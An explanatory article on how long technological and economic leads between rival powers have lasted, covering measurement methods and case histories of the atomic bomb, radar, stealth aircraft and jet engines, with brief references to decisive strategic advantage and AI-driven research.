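# How long technological and economic leads between rival powers have lasted

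## What a lead is and how its length is measured

A technological lead is the advantage a state or firm has when it can build or do something its rivals cannot yet match. An economic lead is an advantage over rivals in output or income. Britain led the world in industry for much of the nineteenth century. The United States then took the industrial lead and added leads in nuclear weapons, computers and military aircraft. In most of these fields, a rival eventually narrowed the gap. Historians, economists and military planners have tried to work out how long such leads last and what ends them. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have taken up the same question because AI systems that do research might help a leader stay ahead.

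The right policy depends on how long a lead will last. A government whose lead will fade in four years has that long to bargain, arm or build, and it gains little from plans that need twenty. If the lead compounds, the rival has the more urgent problem, since catching up gets harder each year it waits. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) warns that a government may overreact to a lead that would have faded anyway, or miss the conditions under which an early lead becomes durable.

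Two terms from the debate about AI describe the extreme cases. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined a decisive strategic advantage as "a level of technological and other advantages" sufficient for "complete world domination". A power with this advantage may choose not to use it, out of caution or scruple. Whether an advantage is decisive also depends on the rivals of the day. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Sytsma's term, decisive economic advantage, means an economic lead that feeds on itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Unlike Bostrom's definition, which sets a threshold, Sytsma's depends on whether the lead is growing, so a country that is far ahead does not meet it if the gap is closing.

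### Lead time, level gap and share of world output

People measure leads in three ways. Lead time is the number of months or years a follower needs to reach the leader's current level. The level gap is how much better or richer the leader is than the follower at one moment, as a ratio. Share of world output is one country's production as a percentage of the world total.

A lead in ideas and a lead in time can move in opposite directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, once made an argument that treated them as the same thing, and withdrew it in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage"). He gives the example of two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows all the way up the ramp, but the second car is still three seconds behind at the top.

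A country's share of world output is an even less precise measure of its lead. If a country makes 40 of the world's 100 units of output, and later 60 out of 200, its output has grown by 50 percent while its share has fallen from 40 to 30 percent. These figures don't determine how many years ahead of any particular rival it is. A populous country can also hold a large share of world output while its average worker's productivity is decades behind the frontier.

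*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow 2017), a thesis at the US Air Force's graduate school for strategists, uses an index of national capability that combines each state's share of the world's military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, population and urban population. Through the 1980s the Soviet Union scored 0.16 to 0.17 and the United States 0.12 to 0.13, although only the United States had stealth aircraft, which are hard for radar to detect. The index measures shares of resources rather than output, but the same lesson applies, because steel and headcount put the Soviet Union ahead while it was falling behind in electronics and aircraft design.

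### Converting years into ratios

Lead time and level gap do have an exact relation when growth is steady. Suppose the leader's level grows at a continuous rate g, and the follower today stands where the leader stood τ years ago. In those τ years the leader multiplied its level by e^(gτ), and that factor is the present ratio R between them. Taking logarithms,

ln R = g × τ

If the frontier grows at 2 percent a year, its level is e^0.4, or about 1.49, times that of a follower 20 years behind. If it grows at 20 percent a year, the same ratio amounts to a lag of only 2 years. A claim that one country is "50 percent ahead" therefore can't be converted into years without the growth rate.

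The formula gives the number of years since the leader was at the follower's present level. How long the follower will need to close the gap depends on its own growth rate, h. It will reach the leader's present level in ln R / h years and, if h is larger than g, will catch up with the still-growing leader in ln R / (h − g) years. If R is again 1.49, and the leader grows at 2 percent and the follower at 4, the follower is 20 years behind by the formula, but it will reach the leader's present level in 10 years and catch up with the leader in 20. If both grow at 2 percent, the follower is still 20 years behind and will reach the leader's present level in 20 years, but it will never catch up.

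Real data show how far apart the backward and forward counts can be. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito (2006), in *World Technology Usage Lags*, asked of each country how many years had passed since the United States last had that country's present income per head. For the year 2000 the answers were 14 years for France and Japan, 60 for Mexico and 106 for China. They made the same calculation for 1950, and subtracting the lags from the two dates gives the American year that each country had reached:

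| Country | Lag in 1950 (years) | Lag in 2000 (years) | Equivalent US year, 1950 | Equivalent US year, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 172 | 24 | 1778 | 1976 |
| South Korea | 183 | 34 | 1767 | 1966 |
| Ireland | 56 | 13 | 1894 | 1987 |
| China | 316 | 106 | 1634 | 1894 |
| Argentina | 16 | 59 | 1934 | 1941 |

South Korea was 183 years behind the United States in 1950, but by 2000 it had passed the American level of 1950. Counted forward, the American lead time over it was therefore less than 50 years. Argentina was only 16 years behind in 1950 but by 2000 had still not reached the American level of 1950. The very long lags are somewhat doubtful because they rest on estimates of colonial American income, which grew so slowly that a small difference in level translates into many decades.

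The lag in years can also shrink while the ratio stays constant. Across 138 countries, Comin and colleagues found that those furthest behind in 1950 tended to cut their lags the most by 2000, although standard studies of the same period find no general tendency for poor countries to grow faster than rich ones. Both can be true because the standard studies compare growth over the same calendar years, while the change in a lag depends on how fast the United States grew at the same stage of development, when its growth was slower. A poor country that merely matched modern American growth would keep its ratio constant but go through those earlier stages faster than the United States did, so its lag would shrink.

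### When a lead begins and ends

Measuring how long a lead lasted requires a start date and an end date, and most leads have several defensible candidates for each. A monopoly on a technology ends when a rival first has it, but superiority lasts until the rival has enough of it to cancel the advantage, which may be much later.

Brow dates the end of the American atomic lead to the end of the monopoly, four years after Hiroshima. He reasons that once each side could destroy the other, a larger stockpile gave neither a usable edge. But he also reports that in 1960 the Soviet Union had 354 strategic warheads against 3,127 American ones, about one for every nine. If that ratio would have mattered in a war, the lead ended after 1960 and lasted more than fifteen years. The later date makes the lead nearly four times as long, and choosing between the two dates requires a judgement about deterrence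 that archival evidence cannot settle.

The American lead in stealth aircraft is harder to measure, since both its start and its end are uncertain. It might start in 1984, when US officials were already confident that they had a lead, in November 1988, when they revealed the aircraft to the public, or in 1989, when it first flew in combat over Panama. It might end in March 1999, when Serbian forces shot one down, or in 2002, the date Brow prefers. The shortest combination gives 10 years and the longest 18. Brow's end date is itself imprecise, because it is the year in which a Washington think tank published its first papers on "anti-access" strategies, the Chinese and Russian defences meant to keep American forces at a distance. Those defences did not copy stealth. The Soviet Union had also put its money into air defence, though Brow thinks it had the science and industry to build stealth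 aircraft. If a lead is counted as over only when a rival has the same machine, the measure misses leads lost in this way.

Secrecy makes it harder to date the start of a lead. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whose theory Brow draws on, holds that military innovations normally begin to spread at a demonstration point, when their use shows everyone that they work. Secret laboratory work before that point lengthens the leader's head start, but the follower may not have been trying to develop the same innovation during that time.

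A civilian technology can also arrive in a country long before many people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), a study of 25 major technologies in 139 countries, uses one parameter for how late a technology arrives and another for how intensively the country then uses it. The economist David Weil had argued that technology lags must be much shorter than income lags. If technology explained the whole income gap and improved at 2 percent a year, he reasoned, India would be using American methods from a century earlier, yet Indian firms had computers and mobile phones. Comin and colleagues replied that the number of computers matters as well as their presence. Measured by use per head, Spain in 2002 was 13 years behind the United States in personal computers, and Uruguay in 1990 was 41 years behind in electricity. Across ten technologies, the lags in use were often about as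 long as the lags in income.

The same distinction matters when judging a race in AI. Jeffrey Ding, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal*, argues that the American and Chinese governments care too much about breakthroughs, and that using the technology across many industries may matter more in the long run. Sytsma likewise tracks three separate gaps: the quality of each side's AI, how widely it is used, and the hardware available to run it. A follower can close the gap in quality while remaining far behind in use and hardware.

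### Leads of firms and leads of states

A firm may be three months ahead of its nearest domestic competitor while its country is two years ahead of the nearest foreign power. If an engineer leaves the firm for that competitor, the firm's lead shrinks but the country's does not. How long leads between firms have lasted therefore cannot be applied directly to rivalry between states.

The size of the lead needed for dominance differs even more. In the discussion of Bostrom's book under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries if its productivity rose a thousandfold, and would have only a modest fraction of world output if it rose ten-thousandfold. A major state already has a large fraction. Christiano accepts that a great power could pull far enough ahead in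 technology to win a war easily. Kokotajlo agrees about states but thinks the comparison understates what firms can do, since small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagines a company taking over a government through lobbying and activism rather than by force. They therefore disagree partly about whether a firm must match a state's resources or can gain control of them.

### How followers catch up

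Diffusion is the spread of a technology to those who do not have it, whether by trade, publication, migration, copying or theft. It allows catch-up growth, the fast growth of a poorer economy that adopts methods developed elsewhere. De Long (1988), in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?*, sets out the argument that the rich countries' advantage comes from a storehouse of industrial and administrative technology that is open to every nation, and that every nation has strong reasons to use it.

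Some nations take a long time to adopt a leader's technology because they lack absorptive capacity, the skills, suppliers and institutions needed to use it. For example, a factory with perfect drawings of an engine cannot build it without a source of the right alloy. Followers may also lack tacit knowledge, the know-how that people and organisations gain through practice and that drawings and documents do not carry, such as a machinist's sense of when a part is about to fail. Tacit knowledge is harder to steal than a blueprint, which a spy can take in an afternoon, because it usually moves with people or has to be relearned through practice.

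In AI-automated research, AI systems do most of the research, including research on better AI. If each improvement in AI speeds up the next, the result may be an intelligence explosion, a burst of rapid progress. Either development could change how fast the leader advances and how fast a follower can learn what the leader knows.

### Which leads get studied

The leads that historians write about are not a representative sample. Races become famous when the follower catches up unusually fast or never catches up. Historians write fewer books about leads that faded at an ordinary pace, or about technologies that no rival thought worth pursuing. Brow says he included stealth mainly because the advantage lasted so long, so an average over his cases would partly reflect how he chose them.

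Economists met this problem in the 1980s. William Baumol had found that the productivity levels of sixteen industrial nations had converged since 1870. De Long objected in *Have Productivity Levels Converged?* that the finding was "guaranteed by construction", because the sample consisted of nations that had since become rich and left out those that had looked promising in 1870 but then stagnated. When he instead chose countries by how likely they had looked to converge at the start, he found no strong link between their starting level and their later growth. Studies of technological races could avoid the same problem by listing the leads that existed at some date and following all of them, including those that have not yet ended.

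No single kind of evidence measures the length of a lead well. Case histories give dates and motives and show what a rival copied, stole or countered, but there are few of them, and researchers chose them knowing how they ended. Output statistics cover many countries over a century or more, but a country's falling share of output may reflect a rival's recovery from war or population growth as much as better technology. Natural experiments are events, such as a change in access to foreign secrets, that affected some industries or regions but not similar ones. They provide the best evidence on causes, though usually for one channel in one period. Mathematical models can show which assumptions make a lead shrink or grow, but not how often those assumptions hold. Measurements of AI systems can put the gap between two models in months, but only for the few years since testing began and for tasks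 that have tests.

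## Case histories of radar, the atomic bomb and stealth aircraft

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, one month and thirteen days. It began on 16 July 1945, when the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, exploded its first device in the Trinity test in New Mexico. It ended with the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

Most of the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic tests came from the Soviet Union's late start. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, dates full American commitment to September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took over the project and the government gave it top priority. The Soviet government had supported a small programme since 1939, but it cut the work back after the German invasion and had only about 20 scientists working on it in 1943. Its all-out effort began in August 1945, after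 Hiroshima, almost three years later than the American one. The United States took two years and ten months from full commitment to a first test. The Soviet Union took four years, fourteen months longer, although it was working with stolen American plans.

### When the nuclear lead ended

After 1949 the United States no longer had a nuclear monopoly, but it had far more bombs than the Soviet Union. The table uses yearly estimates by the nuclear analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, reproduced in CNDP India's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*. The last column, calculated from those estimates, shows how many years earlier the American stockpile had been the size of the Soviet one.

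| End of year | US warheads | Soviet warheads | US warheads per Soviet warhead | Soviet lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1949 | 235 | 1 | 235 | about 4 |
| 1953 | 1,436 | 120 | 12 | 5 |
| 1956 | 4,618 | 426 | 11 | 6 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 13 | 7 |
| 1964 | 31,056 | 5,221 | 6 | 8 |

In 1953 the Soviet Union had about a third of the 300 to 400 warheads sometimes claimed in online debates, and its stockpile did not reach that size until 1956. The table also shows that, although the ratio between the American and Soviet stockpiles fell steeply after 1949, the Soviet lag in years doubled because the United States was building bombs so fast in the 1950s.

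All such counts are estimates. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) attributes the lack of exact numbers to government secrecy. The Soviet figures are less reliable than the American ones because Moscow published almost nothing about its forces.

A Soviet bomb did not threaten an American city until an aircraft or missile could carry it there. *US - USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (Norris and Cochran 1997) begins its count of Soviet intercontinental forces in 1956, eleven years after the Trinity test, with 40 bombers and 120 warheads. Shorter-range Soviet aircraft, which its tables leave out, could threaten American allies in Europe sooner.

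The Soviet Union took longer to achieve assured retaliation, the ability to devastate an attacker even after a surprise attack. In 1962 it had 497 strategic warheads, but most were bombs for aircraft. It did not keep its bombers on alert, so an American first strike might have caught many of them on the ground. By 1965 it had 220 missiles of its two main early types, 78 of them at sites hardened against attack. It is therefore reasonable to date Soviet assured retaliation to the mid-1960s, about twenty years after Trinity. That date depends on how much destruction is enough to deter an attack, though, and a president unwilling to lose even a few cities had reason to hold back from 1956 onward.

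Parity in numbers came later still. According to Vaynman and Williams (2005), in an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, the American stockpile peaked at 31,700 in 1966, while the Soviet one kept growing, to more than 40,700 in 1986. By standard estimates, the Soviet stockpile overtook the American one in about 1978. In strategic warheads alone, the United States still led by 9,000 to 7,000 at the start of 1981, according to Pentagon figures reprinted by Norris and Cochran. But the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997) notes that the Soviet Union had considerably more total explosive power in the later Cold War. The American nuclear lead thus lasted 4, 11, 20 or more than 30 years, depending on what a rival must have to end it.

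### The hydrogen bomb, the long-range missile and the satellite

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light nuclei, which can release far more energy than splitting heavy ones (fission). The United States tested its first such device in November 1952. Brow counts the Soviet test of August 1953 as its equivalent, a lag of nine months, which he treats as further evidence that spying had eroded the American lead. Vaynman and Williams also credit both powers with hydrogen bombs by 1953. But Ord notes that the 1953 device drew most of its energy from fission and that the first true Soviet fusion bomb came in 1955. By that standard the lag was three years, not much shorter than for the atomic bomb.

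The order of the later nuclear powers changed from one generation of weapons to the next. France tested an atomic bomb in 1960, four years before China, but China had a hydrogen bomb in 1967, a year before France. China took three years to go from the first weapon to the second, compared with seven for the United States.

The Soviet Union led in long-range rockets. In August 1957 it successfully flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and on 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The United States launched its own satellite on 31 January 1958, less than four months later, and flew its Atlas missile over a full intercontinental range in November 1958, fifteen months after the Soviet flight.

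This head start did not give the Soviet Union a lead in weapons ready for use. Norris and Cochran date the first Atlas on alert to 31 October 1959, and Ord dates the Soviet ICBM to 1960. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 952 US ICBM warheads at the end of 1964. The two early Soviet types peaked in 1965 at less than a quarter as many missiles. The Soviet Union therefore led by more than a year in first flights but had no lead in missiles on alert.

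### What American officials expected

Groves believed the American atomic monopoly would last at least twenty years. As late as 1948 he wrote in the *Saturday Evening Post* that the Soviet Union lacked the precision industry, skilled labour and scientists to repeat the American achievement. The Central Intelligence Agency was less confident, and told President Truman in July 1948 that a Soviet bomb was remotely possible by mid-1950 and most likely in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, almost a year before the earlier date.

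The scientists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, came much closer than Groves. In September 1945 they stated that the work had used no new fundamental principles and that other countries could probably build a bomb "within a few years". Groves had considered only existing Soviet industry and, Brow argues, did not understand how much Stalin was willing to spend, whereas the scientists had asked how hard a bomb would be to build for someone who already knew it was possible.

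In the 1950s American estimates erred in the other direction. New Soviet bombers surprised analysts in 1954, and that year officials admitted in an estimate that they had no firm intelligence on Soviet guided missiles. Officials began to fear that the United States was falling behind in bombers and then in missiles. Photographs from the U-2 spy plane showed that they had overestimated the Soviet bomber force. A government can therefore badly overestimate and badly underestimate the length of its own lead within ten years.

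### What the spies supplied and what they could not

By one Soviet estimate, Soviet intelligence obtained about 10,000 typed pages on the bomb. Its first large success came in September 1941, when John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of the MAUD report, the British study that had found a bomb feasible. Soviet officials had it at about the same time as the American scientists it was meant for.

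The most valuable information came in March 1943, probably from Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist in the British programme. It concerned plutonium, an artificial element that forms inside a nuclear reactor and can fuel a bomb. A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so they split more uranium atoms. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and had calculated that these would not work without enriched uranium, which they could not make. They learned from the stolen papers that the Americans and British were building reactors with natural uranium. They soon worked out that lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice would work, and learned that such a reactor would produce plutonium for a bomb.

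Later reports described the bomb itself. Plutonium explodes properly only if shaped charges crush a ball of it inwards. This technique, called implosion, was among the hardest problems at Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist there, described the method in October 1944. David Greenglass, a machinist, passed on details of the explosive charges in September 1945, and a month later Fuchs gave a very detailed account of the whole weapon.

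The German programme had no comparable spies, so it gives some idea of how much these reports helped. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, rejected it and had to depend on scarce heavy water. They did not try a lattice until February 1945, weeks before Allied troops arrived. A follower that knows which route worked avoids such errors. It also does not have to pay for every route at once, as the United States did when it built a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb side by side. The uranium route cost about three times as much as the plutonium route and produced fewer bombs.

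Ord reports that estimates of the time saved by spying usually fall between one and two years. The historian Richard Rhodes puts it at two, mainly because Soviet scientists learned about plutonium in March 1943 rather than from American disclosures in August 1945. If these estimates are right, a Soviet programme without spies would have tested its bomb in 1950 or 1951, still well before the date the CIA thought most likely. Espionage therefore explains no more than about half of the CIA's error, and very little of Groves's.

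Uranium supply is one reason to think that materials and industry determined how quickly the Soviet Union could build a bomb. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes of uranium, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet programme, judged that uranium found by Soviet troops in Germany brought the start of its first plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved as much time as the lower estimate for all the spying. The two savings do not simply add up, because a bomb design is of no use until there is plutonium to put in it.

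Los Alamos and all other research took about 8 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and most of the rest went on factories. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak. Spies could tell the Soviet Union which factories to build, but it still had to build them. British scientists, including Fuchs, had worked at Los Alamos with official permission, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. The two countries had similar knowledge, but the Soviet effort was larger and began earlier.

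Some of the most useful information about the atomic bomb was never secret, or stopped being secret at Hiroshima. Before 1945 no government could be sure that a bomb would work at a cost it could bear, and the attack removed that doubt for everyone. Six days later the US government published the Smyth Report, which described much of the production process so that officials could set a clear limit on what could be disclosed. The first edition included a sentence about reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. Censors cut it from the second edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission and realized that the sentence was important.

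Ord infers that rivals would learn the key ideas behind other transformative technologies, including AI, between two months and two years after the breakthrough, even if developers matched the security of Los Alamos. He also gives the main objection, which is that only the Soviet Union spied this well, and it had advantages that may not recur: an existing network of agents, many Western sympathisers with communism, and a wartime alliance in which sharing secrets did not feel like helping an enemy.

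### What the monopoly achieved

The United States had 6 atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 11 a year later, 32 at the end of 1947 and 110 at the end of 1948. Only bombers could deliver them, and these were slow, needed bases within range and would have had to get past Soviet fighters. If every bomb had killed as many people as the one at Hiroshima, where about 140,000 had died after five months, the 32 bombs of 1947 would have killed 4.5 million people and the 235 bombs of 1949 would have killed 33 million. This is a crude estimate, but for comparison, the Soviet Union had just lost some 27 million people in the war with Germany and had kept fighting. The American threat therefore became much more serious only as the monopoly was ending.

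American nuclear superiority was probably greatest in the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended. At the end of 1950 the United States had 369 bombs to the Soviet Union's 5, and the Soviet Union was still years from having an intercontinental bomber force. Truman decided against using nuclear weapons in Korea during this period. Fear of equal retaliation cannot explain that decision, so the limits on how the United States used its lead were partly political and moral.

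Brow credits the monopoly with two benefits. It offset the much larger Soviet army in Europe, which allowed the United States to send soldiers home and return factories to civilian work. It also gave American leaders the confidence to remain committed to Europe and to stand firm when the Soviet Union blockaded Berlin in 1948. Both claims are plausible, but they depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the bomb. The monopoly did not prevent the blockade or Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

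Some senior officials wanted to preserve the monopoly by attacking any country that tried to build a bomb. The mathematician John von Neumann also favoured an early attack on the Soviet Union, because he thought nuclear war was inevitable and would be better fought before the other side was armed. His argument depends on how likely that war was. If the chance was small, an attack would have killed millions to prevent something unlikely. The Cold War ended without nuclear war, but that does not settle how likely it was.

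A preventive strike also faced practical objections. The United States did not know where all the Soviet nuclear sites were, and its bombs could not have stopped the Soviet army from advancing into Western Europe in response. Official forecasts also weakened the case for a strike, since a government that expects its monopoly to last another five or fifteen years has little reason to start a war at once. The Truman administration rejected preventive strikes and accepted that it could not keep the monopoly for long. In hindsight, the United States had an enormous advantage before 1949, but it is doubtful that this was a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

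In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to prevent an arms race. Roosevelt was receptive, but Churchill refused. Ord thinks they would have lost little by trying, because Soviet spies already had the secret, though he doubts anyone can say how much it would have helped.

### Brow's comparison of three leads

Brow finds that the advantage lasted about nine months for British early-warning radar in 1940, four years for the atomic bomb, and nearly twenty years for stealth aircraft. He compares the three cases on four variables: political context (who the rivals were and how many powers mattered); capacity in science, industry and resources; security (how well each side kept its secrets); and what he calls systemic integration, the extent to which a military builds a technology into its organisation and strategy.

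Germany had better radar equipment than Britain. Its Freya sets, in use by 1938, worked at shorter wavelengths than the British Chain Home stations and were more accurate. Germany also scored almost twice as high as Britain on the index of national capability in 1940. Britain's advantage came from the Dowding system, named after the head of Fighter Command, which linked the radar stations to a central command that could send up fighters only when and where they were needed. British planners had one clear purpose, to stop bombers from reaching their cities as they had in the First World War, and their scientists and officers worked on it together. German commanders were planning offensives and gave defensive radar less attention.

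British secrecy and German assumptions both helped keep Germany from recognising Britain's radar network. The Chain Home masts stood in plain view, and German receivers picked up their signals. But General Wolfgang Martini, who was responsible for the German effort, could not believe that anyone would use a 12-metre wavelength for radar when his own engineers had moved to much shorter ones. A German intelligence survey of British air power in July 1940 did not mention the radar network.

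Stealth aircraft also began with a problem that most experts thought not worth solving. The distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft depends on the aircraft's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects radar waves. With R for the detection range and σ for the cross-section,

R ∝ σ^(1/4)

Halving an aircraft's radar cross-section shortens the range at which radar can detect it by only 16 percent. The American programme set out in 1974 to cut that range to a tenth, which required reducing the cross-section by a factor of 10,000. Westwick (2021), in *Lessons from Stealth for Emerging Technologies*, traces the engineers' success to decades of government-funded research on how objects scatter radar waves, and to computers that could do the calculations. Pyotr Ufimtsev, a physicist at a Soviet military institute, had openly published a crucial piece of the theory, and the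 US Air Force had it translated.

The resulting aircraft, the F-117, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. Brow writes that the United States had no operational stealth aircraft in the mid-1980s, but Westwick's dates show that it did. The lead lasted 19 years, counted from 1983 to Brow's end date of 2002.

Brow concludes from the three cases that how long an advantage lasts depends on the circumstances, and that integration and an unstable political context do most to make it last. Two evenly matched superpowers watch each other closely, so neither stays ahead for long. He treats industrial capacity as a requirement for competing at all. He ranks security low because it can add "only a slightly increased duration" once a capable rival is trying to catch up.

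### How far the comparison can be trusted

With four variables and three cases, many explanations fit equally well. The leads grew longer as the number of rival great powers fell from several to one to none, which fits Brow's theory. But later inventions also had longer leads, so almost any other factor that increased from 1940 to 1990 would fit too.

Brow also uses a different rule to decide when each lead ended. The atomic bomb lead ends when the rival first tests a bomb, the radar lead when Germany has an effective system of its own, and the stealth lead when rivals develop defences that work around it. The table instead applies the same two rules to all three leads.

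| Technology | Time until a rival had it | Time until a rival could cancel the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| British radar | None, since Germany had its own | About 9 months |
| Atomic bomb | 4 years | 11 to 20 years |
| Stealth aircraft | About 29 years, from the F-117's first flight to that of a Russian stealth fighter in 2010 | About 19 years |

The stealth lead was about seven times as long as the atomic one by the first rule, but the two may have been about equal by the second. The radar figure is weak under either rule. Brow bases the nine months on the Battle of Britain, though historians usually date the battle from July to October 1940, and he concedes that the advantage was more strategic than technological.

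The Soviet Union also collapsed before it caught up in stealth, so how long the American lead over it would have lasted is unknown. From 1983 to 1991 the United States was ahead of a rival that had the scientists and factories to respond, but from 1991 until about 2002 it had no such rival. The countries it used stealth against could not build modern aircraft of any kind, and Iraq's share of world capability in 1990 was less than a tenth of America's. The Cold War therefore shows only that the lead lasted at least eight years against an equal. Even that superiority is inferred, because American stealth aircraft never flew against Soviet air defences in war.

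Brow's argument about secrecy is inconsistent. He ranks it low in general but also writes that it guaranteed the American advantage in stealth until 1991. Westwick's evidence counts against the second claim. Soviet analysts knew of the programme by 1975, within a year of the first studies, because they read about it in the American trade press, but they had no reliable idea of how well the technology worked. Published estimates of the radar cross-section of the B-2, the later stealth bomber, ranged from 5 square metres to a millionth of a square metre. That uncertainty may have mattered, since a government is unlikely to spend heavily on a problem its engineers believe has no solution.

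The atomic case suggests that secrecy matters more than Brow allows. If spying saved the Soviet Union only one or two years, perfect secrecy would still have lengthened a four-year monopoly by a quarter to a half. The lead in stealth lasted much longer, even though the existence of the aircraft leaked and the basic theory had been published. Westwick gives more weight to how hard the aircraft were to manufacture, and the Soviet Union had in any case chosen air defence instead.

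## Case histories of jet engines

Westwick believes that manufacturing difficulty protected the American lead in stealth aircraft. This kind of protection is easier to examine with jet engines, because followers have repeatedly bought or captured complete ones. The Soviet Union received one of Britain's best engines in 1947, and its factories were producing a close copy within about two years. China began work on modern fighter engines in the 1980s, but in December 2026 it was still displaying its upgraded stealth fighter with an older type of engine.

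### How a jet engine works

A jet engine draws in air and squeezes it with a compressor, a series of spinning bladed discs. Fuel burns in the compressed air, and the hot gas drives a turbine, a second set of bladed discs that turns the compressor. The gas then leaves through a nozzle, pushing the aircraft forward. In a turbofan, the type most jets now use, the turbine also turns a fan that sends some air around the hot core. Hotter gas gives more thrust for an engine of the same size, so designers keep raising the temperature, and in modern engines the gas reaching the turbine is hotter than the melting point of the blades. The blades also spin so fast that they tend to stretch. Manufacturers grow each blade as a single crystal of nickel alloy, because hot metal tends to fail along the boundaries between crystals, and add fine holes that spread cooler air over its surface. Tiny faults, such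 as impurities in the cast blades or cooling holes of uneven width, can destroy an engine, according to the security scholar Mauro Gilli in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority*.

### The first jets

Frank Whittle, a British air force officer, applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930 and first ran one in April 1937. Hans von Ohain, a physicist working for the German aircraft maker Heinkel, ran a demonstration engine the same year. Germany flew the first jet aircraft, the Heinkel He 178, on 27 August 1939. Britain flew its first, the Gloster E.28/39, almost 21 months later, on 15 May 1941. Both countries had jet fighters in action by the summer of 1944, so Germany's lead had almost disappeared by the time it could matter in combat. German engines also wore out quickly, partly because wartime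 Germany was short of heat-resistant metals.

The United States caught up with British help. In October 1941 Britain sent it a Whittle engine, drawings and a small team of engineers. General Electric, which already made turbine-driven superchargers for piston engines, ran its own version within six months. An American jet flew in October 1942, 17 months after the first British one. General Electric knew enough to use the design, and the visiting engineers could supply what the drawings left out.

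### The Nene sale and the MiG-15

Soviet engineers had more experience with jets than their late start in production suggests. *A Soviet Quasi-Market for Inventions* (Harrison, 2004) begins its history of Soviet work on jet propulsion in 1932. But the first Soviet jet fighters, which flew in April 1946, used German engines or copies of them, and these engines were weak and short-lived.

That spring Moscow ordered 20 British engines of two types, the Rolls-Royce Nene and the smaller Derwent. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the order came with a threat that a refusal could harm relations and deprive Britain of the Soviet timber it needed. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin warned that the Soviet Union might be making copies in three to five years, but the government approved the sale. In December 1946 a Soviet delegation visited British engine factories. According to *Turbojet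 engines RD-500, RD-45*, it included the aircraft designer Artem Mikoyan, the engine designer Vladimir Klimov and a metallurgist, and Klimov stayed until February.

The responsible minister told Parliament that 25 Nenes and 30 Derwents were delivered in 1947, and that neither engine was still on the secret list (Hansard, 1951). A FlightGlobal report of another debate gives 35 Nenes for 1946 to 1948. The MiG-15, a swept-wing Soviet fighter, first flew on 30 December 1947 with an imported Nene and reached Soviet squadrons in October 1949. By then Soviet factories were producing an almost exact copy of the engine, so Bevin's lower estimate had been about right.

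The engines did not come with everything needed to build them. The Polish Aviation Museum's *Klimow RD-500* states that they came with technical documentation but that the Soviets used their own production technology. The hardest part to reproduce was the metal in the Nene's turbine blades, a British nickel-chromium alloy called Nimonic 80. Chemists could identify its ingredients from a sample, but metallurgists still had to learn how to melt, forge and heat-treat it so that the blades lasted. They developed a Soviet equivalent, and Klimov then enlarged the engine's hot parts to produce the VK-1, which had about a fifth more thrust.

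British officials later estimated that Britain had been about five years ahead in jet engines in 1946 and that the sale had cut the lead by about two years. On those figures, the Soviet Union would have reached Britain's 1946 level in about 1951 without the sale and in about 1949 with it, which fits when the MiG-15 entered service. But the estimate isn't independent evidence, because the officials made it after the MiG-15 had appeared.

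Britain kept its lead in engines even after the Soviet Union copied one of its designs. Rolls-Royce was already developing the Avon, a more advanced engine that entered service in 1951. But Britain had fallen behind in fighters. Australian pilots flying British Meteors in the Korean War found that the Soviet MiG-15, which combined the copied engine with a better wing, outclassed their aircraft.

### China's fighter and airliner engines

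China began producing its first jet engine, a licensed copy of the Nene-derived VK-1, in 1956. Copying later engines took much longer. Rolls-Royce licensed its Spey turbofan to China in 1975, but China did not have a fully domestic version until the early 2000s, more than 25 years later.

China's own designs took about as long. The table compares the main Chinese engines with foreign ones of a similar type. Start dates are approximate because programmes often begin with years of research.

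| Engine | Country | Work began | Entered service |
|---|---|---|---|
| F100 (fighter) | United States | about 1970 | 1976, in the F-15 |
| AL-31F (fighter) | Soviet Union | mid-1970s | 1985, in the Su-27 |
| WS-10 (fighter) | China | mid-1980s | about 2010, in the J-11B |
| F119 (fighter) | United States | early 1980s | 2005, in the F-22 |
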